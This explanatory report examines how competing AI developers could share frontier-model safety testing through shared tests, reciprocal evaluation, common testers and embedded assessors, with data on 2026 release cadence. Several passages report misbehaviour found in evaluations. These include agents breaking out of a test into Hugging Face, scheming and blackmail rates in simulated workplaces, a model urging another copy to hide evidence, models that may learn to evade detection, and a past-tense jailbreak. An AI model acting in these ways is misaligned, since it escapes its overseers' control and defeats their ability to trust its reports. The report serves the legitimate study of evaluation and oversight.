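# How rival AI developers can set up and run shared safety testing of frontier models

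## Why competing developers would test together

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI are among the few companies that can build one. They compete for customers, staff and investors, and each tests its own models for dangers. In a shared testing consortium, two or more such competitors pool part of that testing by sharing tests, testers, access to models, or results.

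Definitions of a "frontier" model differ. In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work. Their launch announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, reserves the term for models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones, which, read literally, excludes every model already on the market. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses it for the most capable existing systems, which suits a testing body better.

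An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model could break into a company's network. The testers build an imitation network of ten machines with known weaknesses, hide a marked file on the innermost machine, and give the model a command line on the outermost. They ask for the file, allow a fixed number of steps, and repeat the test fifty times. If the model fetches the file in 15 of the 50 runs, it scores 30%, though with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 43%. More steps or better tools would probably raise the score, so two developers who both report a score for "hacking ability" may have measured quite different things. The testers also have to keep the model inside the imitation network. In one safety test, a group of OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own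 over many steps) broke into Hugging Face, a real platform for sharing code, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese news report by 李.

In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a model or its safeguards fail. A red team facing the same model would care less about its score than about finding a phrasing or disguise that gets it to help an attacker after it has refused. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, ScaleAI, a company that sells testing, repeats a cycle in which testers target one weakness, draw out the bad behaviour, add it to the standing set of tests, and patch the model with more training. A red team that finds nothing has shown little, because another team might find something the next day.

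### The case for pooling

Any one team has blind spots, which is the simplest reason for rivals to test together. If a team overlooks a given flaw 30% of the time, two independent teams both overlook it 9% of the time, and three teams 2.7%. The gain is smaller when teams tend to overlook the same flaws. If the second team overlooks 80% of the flaws the first one overlooked, the two together still overlook 24%. Gruetzemacher and colleagues called diversity and redundancy the most powerful tools available while the science of evaluation is uncertain, but they doubted that the existing evaluators were diverse, since people with the skills often know each other. It is plausible, though unproven, that rival developers differ more, because each has its own tools and habits.

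Sharing tests also saves money, because developers who worry about the same dangers pay for much the same tests. In an invented example, four developers each spend $5 million building a set of biological-weapons tests and $1 million running it on a model, for a total of $24 million. If they built the set once and shared it, they would spend $9 million, since each would still pay to run it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also worried that expertise could be poorly spread without coordination, with half the evaluators studying deception and nobody looking at long-horizon planning, a model's ability to pursue a goal over many steps. They still wanted some overlap, because a young science needs independent checks of its results. A consortium therefore has to choose which overlaps to keep.

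A developer that judges its own model has a stake in the answer, since a bad result can delay a release it has already paid for. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* applies the auditing principle that management should not be the only judge of whether its own controls work. Gruetzemacher and colleagues argued that the bias reinforces itself. Testers who are penalized for finding problems look less hard and interpret doubtful results favorably. They then find fewer problems, so the company sees less need to spend on testing, and the next tester who does raise a problem meets more resistance. They based this argument on incentives and did not measure the effect. The press reports they cited, about Facebook withholding findings of harm and Google reportedly forcing out a researcher over a paper, do not concern pre-release testing. The incentive is real enough, though whether a consortium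 removes it depends on the design. A rival has no reason to be lenient but may have a reason to be too harsh, and a tester paid by all the members has a reason to keep them all content.

Competition also affects how long developers test. A developer that cuts a six-week test programme to two weeks reaches the market a month earlier. If its rivals do the same, nobody gains a lead and all of them release less-tested models. An agreed minimum testing period would remove the advantage of cutting tests short, if members can see whether the others keep to it and no strong developer stays outside. Getting every strong developer to join is the harder condition to meet, as the list of companies that have signed recent pledges shows.

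### The case against

Testing a rival's model can expose its developer's secrets. To test an unreleased model properly, an outsider may need a version with its safeguards switched off, or an explanation of how the safeguards work. A competitor with that access could learn what the model does best and when its release is due. It could also use the model's answers for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The tests also need to stay secret, because once their questions circulate, developers can train towards them, deliberately or not, and good scores become weak evidence of how safe a model is.

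According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, researchers at Google DeepMind argued that developers are best placed to evaluate the capabilities of their own systems, partly because outsiders do not know the novel parts of unreleased systems. Gruetzemacher and colleagues replied that this argument "rings hollow" because the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects sensitive nuclear sites, including some hardened against attack, and states accept this. The comparison is reasonable, but the agency's inspectors answer to an international body, not a rival state, so it supports a neutral shared tester far better than it supports developers testing each other.

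Another worry is collusion. Rivals who test together may breach competition law if they agree on things that affect the market, such as how long to test, when to release and what to pay evaluators. Gruetzemacher and colleagues proposed fixed prices for frontier evaluations, but conceded in a footnote that US antitrust law covers non-profit bodies and that the scheme might need an exception. Founders can also use a standard to keep others out. 李 reported that some in the industry fear this of the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, a self-regulatory body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan, because developers of open models might have little part in writing its rules.

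A seal of approval may also mean little. If the members write the test and pay the tester, the easy choice is a test that everybody passes, and the public may trust the result more than it deserves. According to 李, one person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum made a related complaint that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worry about a risk by founding an institution. A seal is informative only if some models fail to get it, and pooling does not by itself make that happen.

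### The 2023 consortium proposal

Gruetzemacher and colleagues made an early case for coordination, backed by a detailed design. Of the six outside evaluators they knew of in September 2023, they judged that only the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, had a strong record of objective research. Most of the others had close ties to the developers whose systems they tested. They also identified problems with duplicated work, weakening scrutiny and developers shopping around for lenient evaluators. If a licence requires a pass from any accredited evaluator, the least demanding one attracts the customers, and countries could similarly compete by loosening their regulations.

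They also expected demand for testing to outgrow supply, because within 18 months some organisations would have the computing power to train systems up to a hundred times larger than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. They saw gaps in communication too. Evaluators had no common forum, so findings spread through personal contacts and scattered preprints, without shared definitions or reporting standards. No one had worked out who should act when a test revealed a danger. If one lab's model shows an alarming new ability, rival models of similar size may have it too, and they would keep running if only that lab responded.

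Their remedy was an international body standing between developers, outside evaluators and governments. It would work roughly like this:

1. A developer applies to the consortium before it trains a new model.
2. The consortium compares the planned model with a threshold, based mainly on the computing power that training will use, and classes it as "frontier" or "fringe", their word for advanced systems behind the leading edge.
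3. Frontier models go through continuous red-teaming and evaluation during training, in search of warning signs of the next level on a graded scale of catastrophic risk that Anthropic had devised. Fringe models face equally strict tests without the continuous search for surprises.
4. The consortium, and not the developer, assigns the evaluators, whom it accredits for particular kinds of risk. Each evaluator writes a report that recommends approval or rejection.
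5. When an evaluator finds a dangerous new ability, the consortium alerts the other developers and evaluators, coordinates a response such as a joint pause, and revises its standards.

Step 4 is the strongest part, because it breaks the link between a developer and the evaluator it would like to hire. Other parts conflict with each other. The proposal calls for a more diverse field of evaluators, but also for a small, fixed number of certifications so that evaluators compete on quality. It would have the consortium hide evaluators' identities from developers, but acknowledges that this may not be realistic in so small a field. Fixed prices raise the antitrust problem above. The proposal leaves funding open and suggests that members with a conflict of interest, above all developers, might belong without a say in decisions or standards. Developers would then be more clients of the consortium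 than owners, and it is hard to see why they would set up such a body unless a government pressed them. The proposal does allow the consortium to start small, with a few willing evaluators and at least one developer, or with standards alone.

### From the Frontier Model Forum to the Paris call

Developers have taken smaller steps themselves. The founders of the Frontier Model Forum promised a public library of evaluations, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Outside pressure grew sharply in September 2026, when more than twenty leaders called for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*). Days earlier, OpenAI had confirmed that it was working with rivals on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google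 are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* made the plan public. Stan (2026) noted in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies had first wanted federal oversight.

The Paris call for AI safety and security followed on 9 November 2026, at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Its full text, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits the developers who signed to "support the evaluation of models by qualified independent evaluators". This support applies only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in a manner "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a developer that already lets in an outside evaluator now and then could sign without changing anything.

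In a separate, firmer passage, all the signatories commit in more general terms to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent third-party evaluation. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools and stress-test results. This is the part of the call closest to pooling, but none of the signatories promises to test a competitor's model or to pay for a common tester.

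Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, also pointed out that the call sets no shared limits on risk, and reported a complaint from CeSIA, a French safety group, that it lacks teeth. BetaKit found it unclear how anyone would enforce it. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Dutch government's copy lists nine states and nine companies as signatories, while the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies and is still open to additions. Google and Meta did sign the voluntary White House accord of September, under which each company partners with an outside evaluator, but only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both agreements.

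Governments have since moved towards requiring outside testing. A day after Paris, Australia announced that it would legislate to make frontier developers allow independent evaluation, but gave no start date or thresholds, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). In early December the White House's SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A developer that hires its own auditor does not share its testing with rivals, and the shopping problem comes back. But if every developer must pay for outside testing anyway, sharing it adds less cost.

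| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| July 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launch the Frontier Model Forum (Google) |
| October 2023 | Gruetzemacher and colleagues propose an international consortium for AI risk evaluations |
| 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models |
| 15 September 2026 | OpenAI says it is working with rivals on a standards body (The Straits Times) |
| 21 September 2026 | World leaders call for mandatory testing and independent evaluation (Hindustan Times) |
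| 24 September 2026 | Press reports name the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan) |
| 29 September 2026 | Six companies sign the White House accord (National Law Review) |
| 9 November 2026 | States and companies sign the Paris call (Government.nl) |
| 10 November 2026 | Australia announces plans for compulsory independent evaluation (Piper Alderman) |
| By 4 December 2026 | The SI Force sets a 31 December deadline for hiring auditors (Hashim and colleagues) |

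### The decisions a founder faces

Developers who want to go further than these pledges have to decide first what to pool, because that determines how much access members need to each other's models. Most of the later difficulties come from that access.

1. What do the members pool, and who runs the tests? They can share test materials, test each other's models, or fund a common tester.
2. How do the tests keep up when members change their models often, and which changes call for new testing?
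3. Does the consortium have an end date? Partners who know which round is the last may behave differently in it, so the choice between a fixed term, a renewable one and an open-ended partnership affects more than paperwork.
4. Which legal form lets rivals cooperate on testing without breaking competition law?
5. Who may join, who votes, and who protects the testers from the members?
6. Which findings do members share, with whom and how soon, and how do they keep trade secrets out of them?
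7. Who pays, and in what proportion?

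## Deciding what to pool and who runs the tests

Developers can pool safety testing in four main ways. They can share tests that each runs on its own models, test each other's models, pay for a common tester, or use outside evaluators who work for several developers. The access these require ranges from none to handing over a model weeks before its release. A tester with more access can find more kinds of problems but also learns more of the developer's secrets.

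### Shared tests that each developer runs itself

Members agree on a set of tests, a scoring method, and settings such as how many attempts a model gets, which tools it can use, and whether its safeguards stay on. Each member then runs the tests on its own models and reports the scores. All members see the questions and scores, but only the developer sees its model's answers. Because developers don't have to hand over their models, a cautious legal department will probably accept this arrangement more easily than the others.

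Shared tests work well for dangers that someone already knows how to test for, but they are poor at finding new ones. They also depend on honest reporting. Suppose a model breaks into an imitation network in 30% of attempts, and each run of the test has 50 attempts. A developer that runs the test five times and reports only the lowest score will report about 22% on average, without inventing any data. Members can prevent this by declaring in advance which run will count, or by having another body run the official test.

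MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics, runs the official test itself for AILuminate, its safety benchmark for chatbots. Version 1.0, released in December 2024, has 24,000 prompts in twelve categories of hazard, including violent crime, indiscriminate weapons and defamation. Developers can practise on half of the prompts, and MLCommons keeps the other half hidden. Software scores the replies, and each system gets one of five grades from "Poor" to "Excellent". Most of the grades depend on how often the system gives unsafe replies compared with a reference system, so "Good" means only that the system is about as safe as the reference. Later versions may differ.

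Each prompt in version 1.0 is a single request, so a good grade is evidence about how a chatbot handles ordinary misuse but almost no evidence about whether a model could hack a company over several hundred steps. Tests of dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or weapons knowledge, are also harder to share, because their details may help an attacker and because any test becomes less informative as developers learn its contents.

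### Testing each other's models

In reciprocal testing, two developers agree on which models and behaviours to test and give each other access. Each runs its in-house tests on the other's model, shows the other the results, and publishes them. The tester sees the model's answers, and the company being tested can in principle see the questions as they arrive on its servers, so it can learn something about the tests.

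OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in June and early July 2025, and both published their results on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Of these, o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) ran Anthropic's tests on the same six models and reported the results in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*.

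Both teams worked through the public API, which outside programmers use to send requests to a model. Each company relaxed some of its models' external safety filters that would have blocked the tests. Neither company tested the other's consumer products, which can have extra instructions and filters, and neither handed over an unreleased model. GPT-5 came out too late for the exercise. Anthropic also left out o3-pro, which did not work with its tools, and every test that relies on a model's private reasoning text. OpenAI did see Claude's reasoning and quoted it in its write-up.

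OpenAI found that, with web browsing switched off, the Claude models refused to answer questions about facts and people as much as 70% of the time, so they rarely stated something false. On the questions about people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as they did, but it also invented more. The Claude models and o3 got perfect scores in a test where users try to trick a model into revealing a password. Claude did less well than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training. One effective jailbreak was to ask how people did a harmful thing "in the past".

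OpenAI also tested for scheming, which here means taking a forbidden action or lying about one. It had worked with Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, to build 13 simulated workplaces that put a model's goals in conflict. In one, a model gets access to a restricted tool only by promising not to use it, then finds that the tool would give a much better result. OpenAI ran each scenario 100 times and averaged the scheming rates. It found that o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least, and that there was almost no difference between the two companies' models overall. Mint later reported that the exercise had found Anthropic's models more likely to deceive testers, which does not fit the overall result.

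Anthropic relied mainly on an auditing agent, a version of Claude that plays the user and invents situations over long conversations. Another copy of Claude then scored roughly 1,250 of these conversations without being told which model it was reading. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were often willing to help with clearly harmful requests, including buying nuclear materials on the dark web and planning attacks on sporting events, and a simple direct request was usually enough. Every model except o3 struggled to some degree with sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them inappropriately. o3 refused harmless requests in about 4% of conversations, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. In a separate fictional scenario that tempts a model to use blackmail, o3 used it in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. Anthropic had changed the scenario to make it work with these two models, so it warned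 against comparing their rates with those of the other models.

The write-ups are candid about how little the comparisons can bear:

- OpenAI had written most of its scheming scenarios by looking for situations in which its own smaller reasoning models failed. Claude's weak points may lie elsewhere.
- When OpenAI's staff checked the jailbreak results by hand, they concluded that most of the gap between Claude and their own reasoning models came from mistakes by the automatic grader.
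- Anthropic ran the OpenAI models in a text-only setup that it had built for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6% of all conversations, almost certainly because of that setup.
- Bowman and colleagues described their absolute scores as not meaningful, since they depended on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting prompts. Only clear differences between models counted for something.

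Anthropic's own results are also inconsistent. The summary of its write-up rates o4-mini as well aligned as Claude or better, but the section on the auditing agent groups it with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as worse than Claude on many measures. o3 did better than Claude with that agent, but not with a second one that chose its own lines of attack. If one company's two tools can rank the same model differently, a single reciprocal test is a weak basis for saying whose model is safer.

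I think the exercise improved the tests more than the models. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings generally matched its existing research priorities, and it valued the unusual scenarios that its own staff had not thought of. Those scenarios support the argument that outside testers can catch a developer's blind spots. Anthropic learned that its tools were poorly suited to other companies' models. But neither company reported finding a danger that changed a release decision, and they could hardly have done so, since every model was already on sale. Bowman and colleagues expected such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because they take so much organising. They preferred to publish test materials for anyone to use, which lets developers share tests without a consortium.

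### The unfinished agreement of 2026

The two companies later discussed a more formal version. The Information reported the talks on 21 September 2026 in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. According to 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of that report, people familiar with the matter said that the companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement earlier in the year. Each company would get API access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones, and would promise not to keep the other's data.

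Press reports then disagreed about whether the talks were still going on. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, and Mint both described a continuing negotiation whose details might change. Two days later Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote that the companies had reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons", citing a summary on a news programme, The AI Daily Brief. All of these accounts go back to a report in The Information. Its headline said the companies were nearing a deal, but its opening placed the idea in "the recent past", before the summer's security incidents. The opening fits talks that had stopped better than talks in progress.

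There is good evidence that lawyers worked on a contract with these terms, but none that anyone signed it. The reason it stalled is unknown. Ehsan offered explanations, including the legal risk to a company that releases a model after a rival's written warning, but these are his own reasoning about what company lawyers would fear. The companies were still cooperating at the time, since they were planning the Standards Authority with Google.

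Even if the companies had signed, the contract would not have given their testers earlier access to models than they had in 2025. The ban on keeping data guards against distillation, but if it covers test transcripts, testers could not go back to them when the other company disputes a finding or to compare this year's model with last year's. Founders who copy the clause could let a neutral third party hold the transcripts.

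### A common tester

A common tester is one body, funded by the members, that tests every member's models. It could work like this:

1. The members agree which dangers the tester covers and pay for its staff and computers.
2. Each member gives the tester a version of its new model before release, or lets the tester's staff use it on the member's premises.
3. The tester runs the same tests on every model with the same number of attempts, but adapts the tools to each model so that an unfamiliar setup does not drag down the score.
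4. The developer gets the full report. The other members get only what the rules allow, such as a warning that a new kind of attack works on several models.

A common tester sees far more than the rivals do, and its main advantage is that it can compare their models. If three models break into the imitation network in about 15% of attempts and a fourth does so in 60%, the tester can be fairly confident that the fourth is more dangerous. If each developer tested only its own model, they could not tell whether the fourth had simply used better tools. A common tester can also notice a flaw shared across the whole industry.

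But if members rely on a single shared tester, no one else will catch the flaws it misses. That tester would miss a given flaw 30% of the time at the rate used earlier, while four independent teams would all miss it only about 0.8% of the time. Members should therefore keep running their own tests.

A tester's mistakes can also affect every developer it serves. According to a headline accompanying ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, misconfigurations at the testing firm Irregular led to incidents involving AI from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Irregular is a contractor, not a shared tester, but members who send all their models to one laboratory would run the same risk.

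The existing body closest to a shared tester is the Frontier Model Forum. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, listed its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They use it to support a fund for independent safety research and a voluntary information-sharing arrangement, about which few details are public. Neither is a laboratory that tests every member's models. Felstead preferred that developers deal directly with each other, which he thought could support binding commitments and a closer exchange of expertise. He also suggested pooling computing power for safety work, which would help smaller developers test properly. A shared tester would be a natural place to house the pooled computing power.

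### Outside evaluators who serve several developers

An outside evaluator makes a separate agreement with each developer on the scope of testing. The developer provides access, and the evaluator applies its own methods and writes a report, which the developer usually checks for confidential material before publication. Accreditation would add a body that vets evaluators and perhaps assigns them, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues proposed in 2023. OpenAI chose its own evaluators for its 2026 engagements.

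METR, a US nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, already works this way. It takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it free access to models. It also tests some models after release without the developer's involvement, as it did with two from the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025. METR can run such tests even if a developer refuses to join a consortium, but only with the access any customer has.

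OpenAI has let outside teams test early versions of its models since GPT-4. Their tests of GPT-5 covered areas including deception, offensive hacking and the planning of laboratory experiments. Outside testers often have little time, though. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the figures that developers and evaluators have published. METR had two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week. SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, had eight days with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. That may be long enough to run a standard set of questions, but it leaves little time to improve a test when a model behaves unexpectedly.

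OpenAI reported incidents in which a model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. If the next model misbehaves much less, it may be safer, or it may have learned to avoid detection. After testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) considered it impossible to tell these apart with ordinary testing before release, because the evidence is in the developer's internal systems. Rivals who test through an API face the same limit, and more time would not remove it.

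Outside testing can cause harm, and evaluators also need rules to prevent it. After incidents in cyber evaluations, OpenAI said it would review how it works with outside testers, including when a test may use the internet, how to isolate it, when to stop it, and whom to tell if something goes wrong. A consortium could write those rules once for all its members.

### Evaluators inside the company

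In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the access of an employee, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Anthropic started a pilot in October with METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the assessors' terms at length.

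| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could work covertly against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions | Sets its own priorities within that one run; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
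| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results about internal-only models; both sides intend a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027 |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers and will publish some findings |

ITPro reported that, depending on the task, the assessors may see source code, training data, monitoring records and copies of a model saved at different points in training. No rival has offered another comparable access. Apollo's terms also handle confidentiality sensibly. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may tell readers how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes the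 fact independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so, so readers at least know that something is missing.

Critics replied that this falls well short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the pilot much more restrictive than the access he had offered. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of the assessors' teams and choose which staff they speak to. thezvi added that the assessors have no access to employees' Slack conversations and that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said the structure makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants to.

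How much these objections matter depends on the question. To find out whether a training run rewarded deception, METR mostly needs the records of that run, which it will get at least in part. To find out whether managers ignored a warning, it would need internal messages and a free choice of whom to interview. Both kinds of investigation also need enough time. Mother Jones reported that after the Hugging Face attack, two METR staff members and a colleague from another nonprofit had six days on site over three visits. They had so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

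Mother Jones also criticised OpenAI for setting different terms for each assessor. An evaluator that negotiates alone can lose access if it asks for too much. Consortium members could instead adopt one standard access agreement that every evaluator uses with every member, covering time on site, interviews and the right to publish. This would pool the terms that developers now negotiate in private, and rivals would never see each other's models.

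### Matching the arrangement to the risk

Most consortia will need more than one of these arrangements, because a tester that can assess one danger well may have no way to assess another.

| Kind of risk | Arrangement that suits it | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful replies to ordinary requests | Shared tests, with a hidden portion that another body runs | Testers know the dangers well and need only the model's answers |
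| Sycophancy, help with misuse and other bad habits in released models | Reciprocal testing | A rival brings scenarios that the maker did not think of, and API access is enough |
| Dangerous abilities in unreleased models, such as hacking or help with biological weapons | A common tester, alongside each member's own tests | The scores have to be comparable, and rivals should not see the model |
| Deception that a model may have learned to conceal | Outside evaluators inside the company | The evidence lies in training records and internal monitoring |
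| Weak or badly designed safety tests | Outside evaluators, or rivals who exchange tests | People who did not write the tests notice the gaps more easily |
| A company breaking its own safety commitments | Outside evaluators with an employee's access | They need internal messages and a free choice of whom to interview |

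## Keeping tests current when models change often

A safety test covers one version of a model, and developers keep replacing versions. Every shared testing arrangement faces this problem, whether the tester is a rival, a shared testing body or an outside evaluator. Its difficulty depends mainly on the time between releases and how long a proper test takes.

### How often the models changed in 2026

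The table lists the general-purpose text and coding models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released between January and 18 November 2026. It leaves out specialised models (such as those for images, voice or robotics), open-weight models (whose files anyone can download) and models that only approved customers can use. If a company released a preview of a model before the full version, the table includes only the preview.

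OpenAI's dates come from its *Changelog*, which gives the day outside programmers could first use each model, except for the last date, which comes from Rojas (2026), *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. Anthropic's dates up to 1 September come from its *Release notes*. Reuters dated Opus 5.5 to 22 September, and the Japanese news site ASCII.jp reported Sonnet 5.5 later that month. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* is undated, but it compares the model with one that Google released on 10 November, and OpenAI was comparing its own new model with Fable 5.2 by 17 November. Fable 5.2 therefore almost certainly launched between those dates. Google's dates come from Google up to October and after that from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which reposts the company's announcements.

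| 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | GPT-5.2-Codex (14) | | |
| February | GPT-5.3-Codex (24) | Opus 4.6 (5), Sonnet 4.6 (17) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (19) |
| March | GPT-5.3 Instant (3), GPT-5.4 (5), GPT-5.4 mini and nano (17) | | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (3) |
| April | GPT-5.5 (24) | Opus 4.7 (16) | |
| May | | Opus 4.8 (28) | Gemini 3.5 Flash (19) |
| June | | Fable 5 (9), Sonnet 5 (30) | |
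| July | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna (9) | Opus 5 (24) | Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite (21) |
| August | | | Gemini 3.7 Flash (13) |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (3), GPT-6 Sol and Luna (22), GPT-6.1 Sol (29) | Fable 5.1 (1), Opus 5.5 (22), Sonnet 5.5 (late) | Gemini 3.8 Flash (2) |
| October | GPT-6.1 Terra (26) | | Gemini 4 Argon (13) |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (17) | Fable 5.2 (10 to 17) | Gemini 4 Carbon (10), Hydrogen (12), Neon (18) |
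| Release dates | 12 | 11 | 10 |
| Average interval | 28 days | 28 days | 30 days |

Each of the three companies averaged about one release every four weeks, but the releases came in bunches. OpenAI released nothing on this list for eleven weeks between April and July, then had three release dates in September. Between 10 and 18 November, the three companies together had five release dates. A consortium of just these three would have faced 33 release dates in 44 weeks.

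Many of the entries are cheaper versions of a model that do not replace it. If we count only each company's top model, OpenAI averaged 64 days between releases and Anthropic about 56. Google replaced its top model after 34 weeks and again four weeks later, so an average would mean little.

Models also change without getting a new number. OpenAI uses the name "chat-latest" for whatever model ChatGPT currently uses, and it changed the version under that name in June, August and October. On 25 September, three days after launching GPT-6 Sol and Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault in how they process images and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. When it fixed a small fault in GPT-5.4's image processing in March, it told customers they didn't need to do anything. Since 8 October, Google has automatically sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so customers who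 changed nothing are now using a different model. Anthropic changed Fable 5's biology safeguards to reduce false alarms but kept the model's name. Any of these changes could alter the result of a safety test, and none appears in the table.

### How much of the time a live model has results

Suppose a developer updates a model every *u* weeks and testing takes *t* weeks from the day of release. For the first *t* weeks of each version's life, nobody has complete results for it. For the remaining *u* − *t* weeks, they do. So the share of the time in which the live version has complete results is

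coverage = (*u* − *t*) / *u* = 1 − *t*/*u*

If *t* is as long as *u* or longer, coverage is zero, because the next version arrives before the testers finish.

If a model is updated every seven weeks, a three-week test gives 57% coverage and a six-week test gives 14%. A delta test, which checks only what an update is likely to have changed, might take one week and give 86%. The next table adds update intervals of four weeks, roughly the average gap between releases of any kind, and nine weeks, close to OpenAI's average for its top model.

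| Length of test | Update every 4 weeks | Update every 7 weeks | Update every 9 weeks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 weeks | 0% | 14% | 33% |
| 3 weeks | 25% | 57% | 67% |
| 1 week (delta test) | 75% | 86% | 89% |

Giving testers access before release shortens the gap. If they get the model *a* weeks early, they have *t* − *a* weeks of work left on release day, and coverage becomes 1 − (*t* − *a*)/*u*. With updates every seven weeks, two weeks of early access raises coverage from 57% to 86% for a three-week test and from 14% to 43% for a six-week test. A one-week delta test with no early access also reaches 86%. Coverage is complete once *a* reaches *t*.

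OpenAI opened a limited preview of GPT‑5.6 Sol on 26 June, 13 days before the general release (*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026). The model then stayed at the top of OpenAI's range for 56 days. If a three-week test had begun on release day, its results would have been available for 62% of that period. Starting with the preview would have raised that to 86%.

The sum slightly overstates the benefit of early access, because developers keep changing a model while others test it. OpenAI, for example, spent several weeks before the GPT-5.6 preview finding weaknesses in its safeguards and hardening them. If a developer patches what the testers measured, the early results only partly apply to the version that ships, so testers still need to run a delta test on that version. The sum also counts only complete results, but a tester who runs the tests for the worst dangers first will know something useful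 within days.

### Which changes should trigger a test

A consortium could test at every release. This rule is hard to dispute and easy to check, but it would have required twelve tests of OpenAI's models by mid-November, including very small ones. It would also have missed the September image fix and every change made under the "chat-latest" name, unless members defined a release as any change to a model or its safeguards.

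Most developers would probably prefer to test only after a material change, meaning one large enough to require new testing under a stated rule. Version numbers are a poor basis for that rule, because a point release can bring large gains in capability. In Anthropic's own comparison, Fable 5.2 scored 49% on a coding test called FrontierCode 2.0, up from 32% for Fable 5.1, and 41% on the Remote Labor Index, up from 18%. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, another point release, was the first public model that OpenAI rated "High" for its ability to speed up the development of AI.

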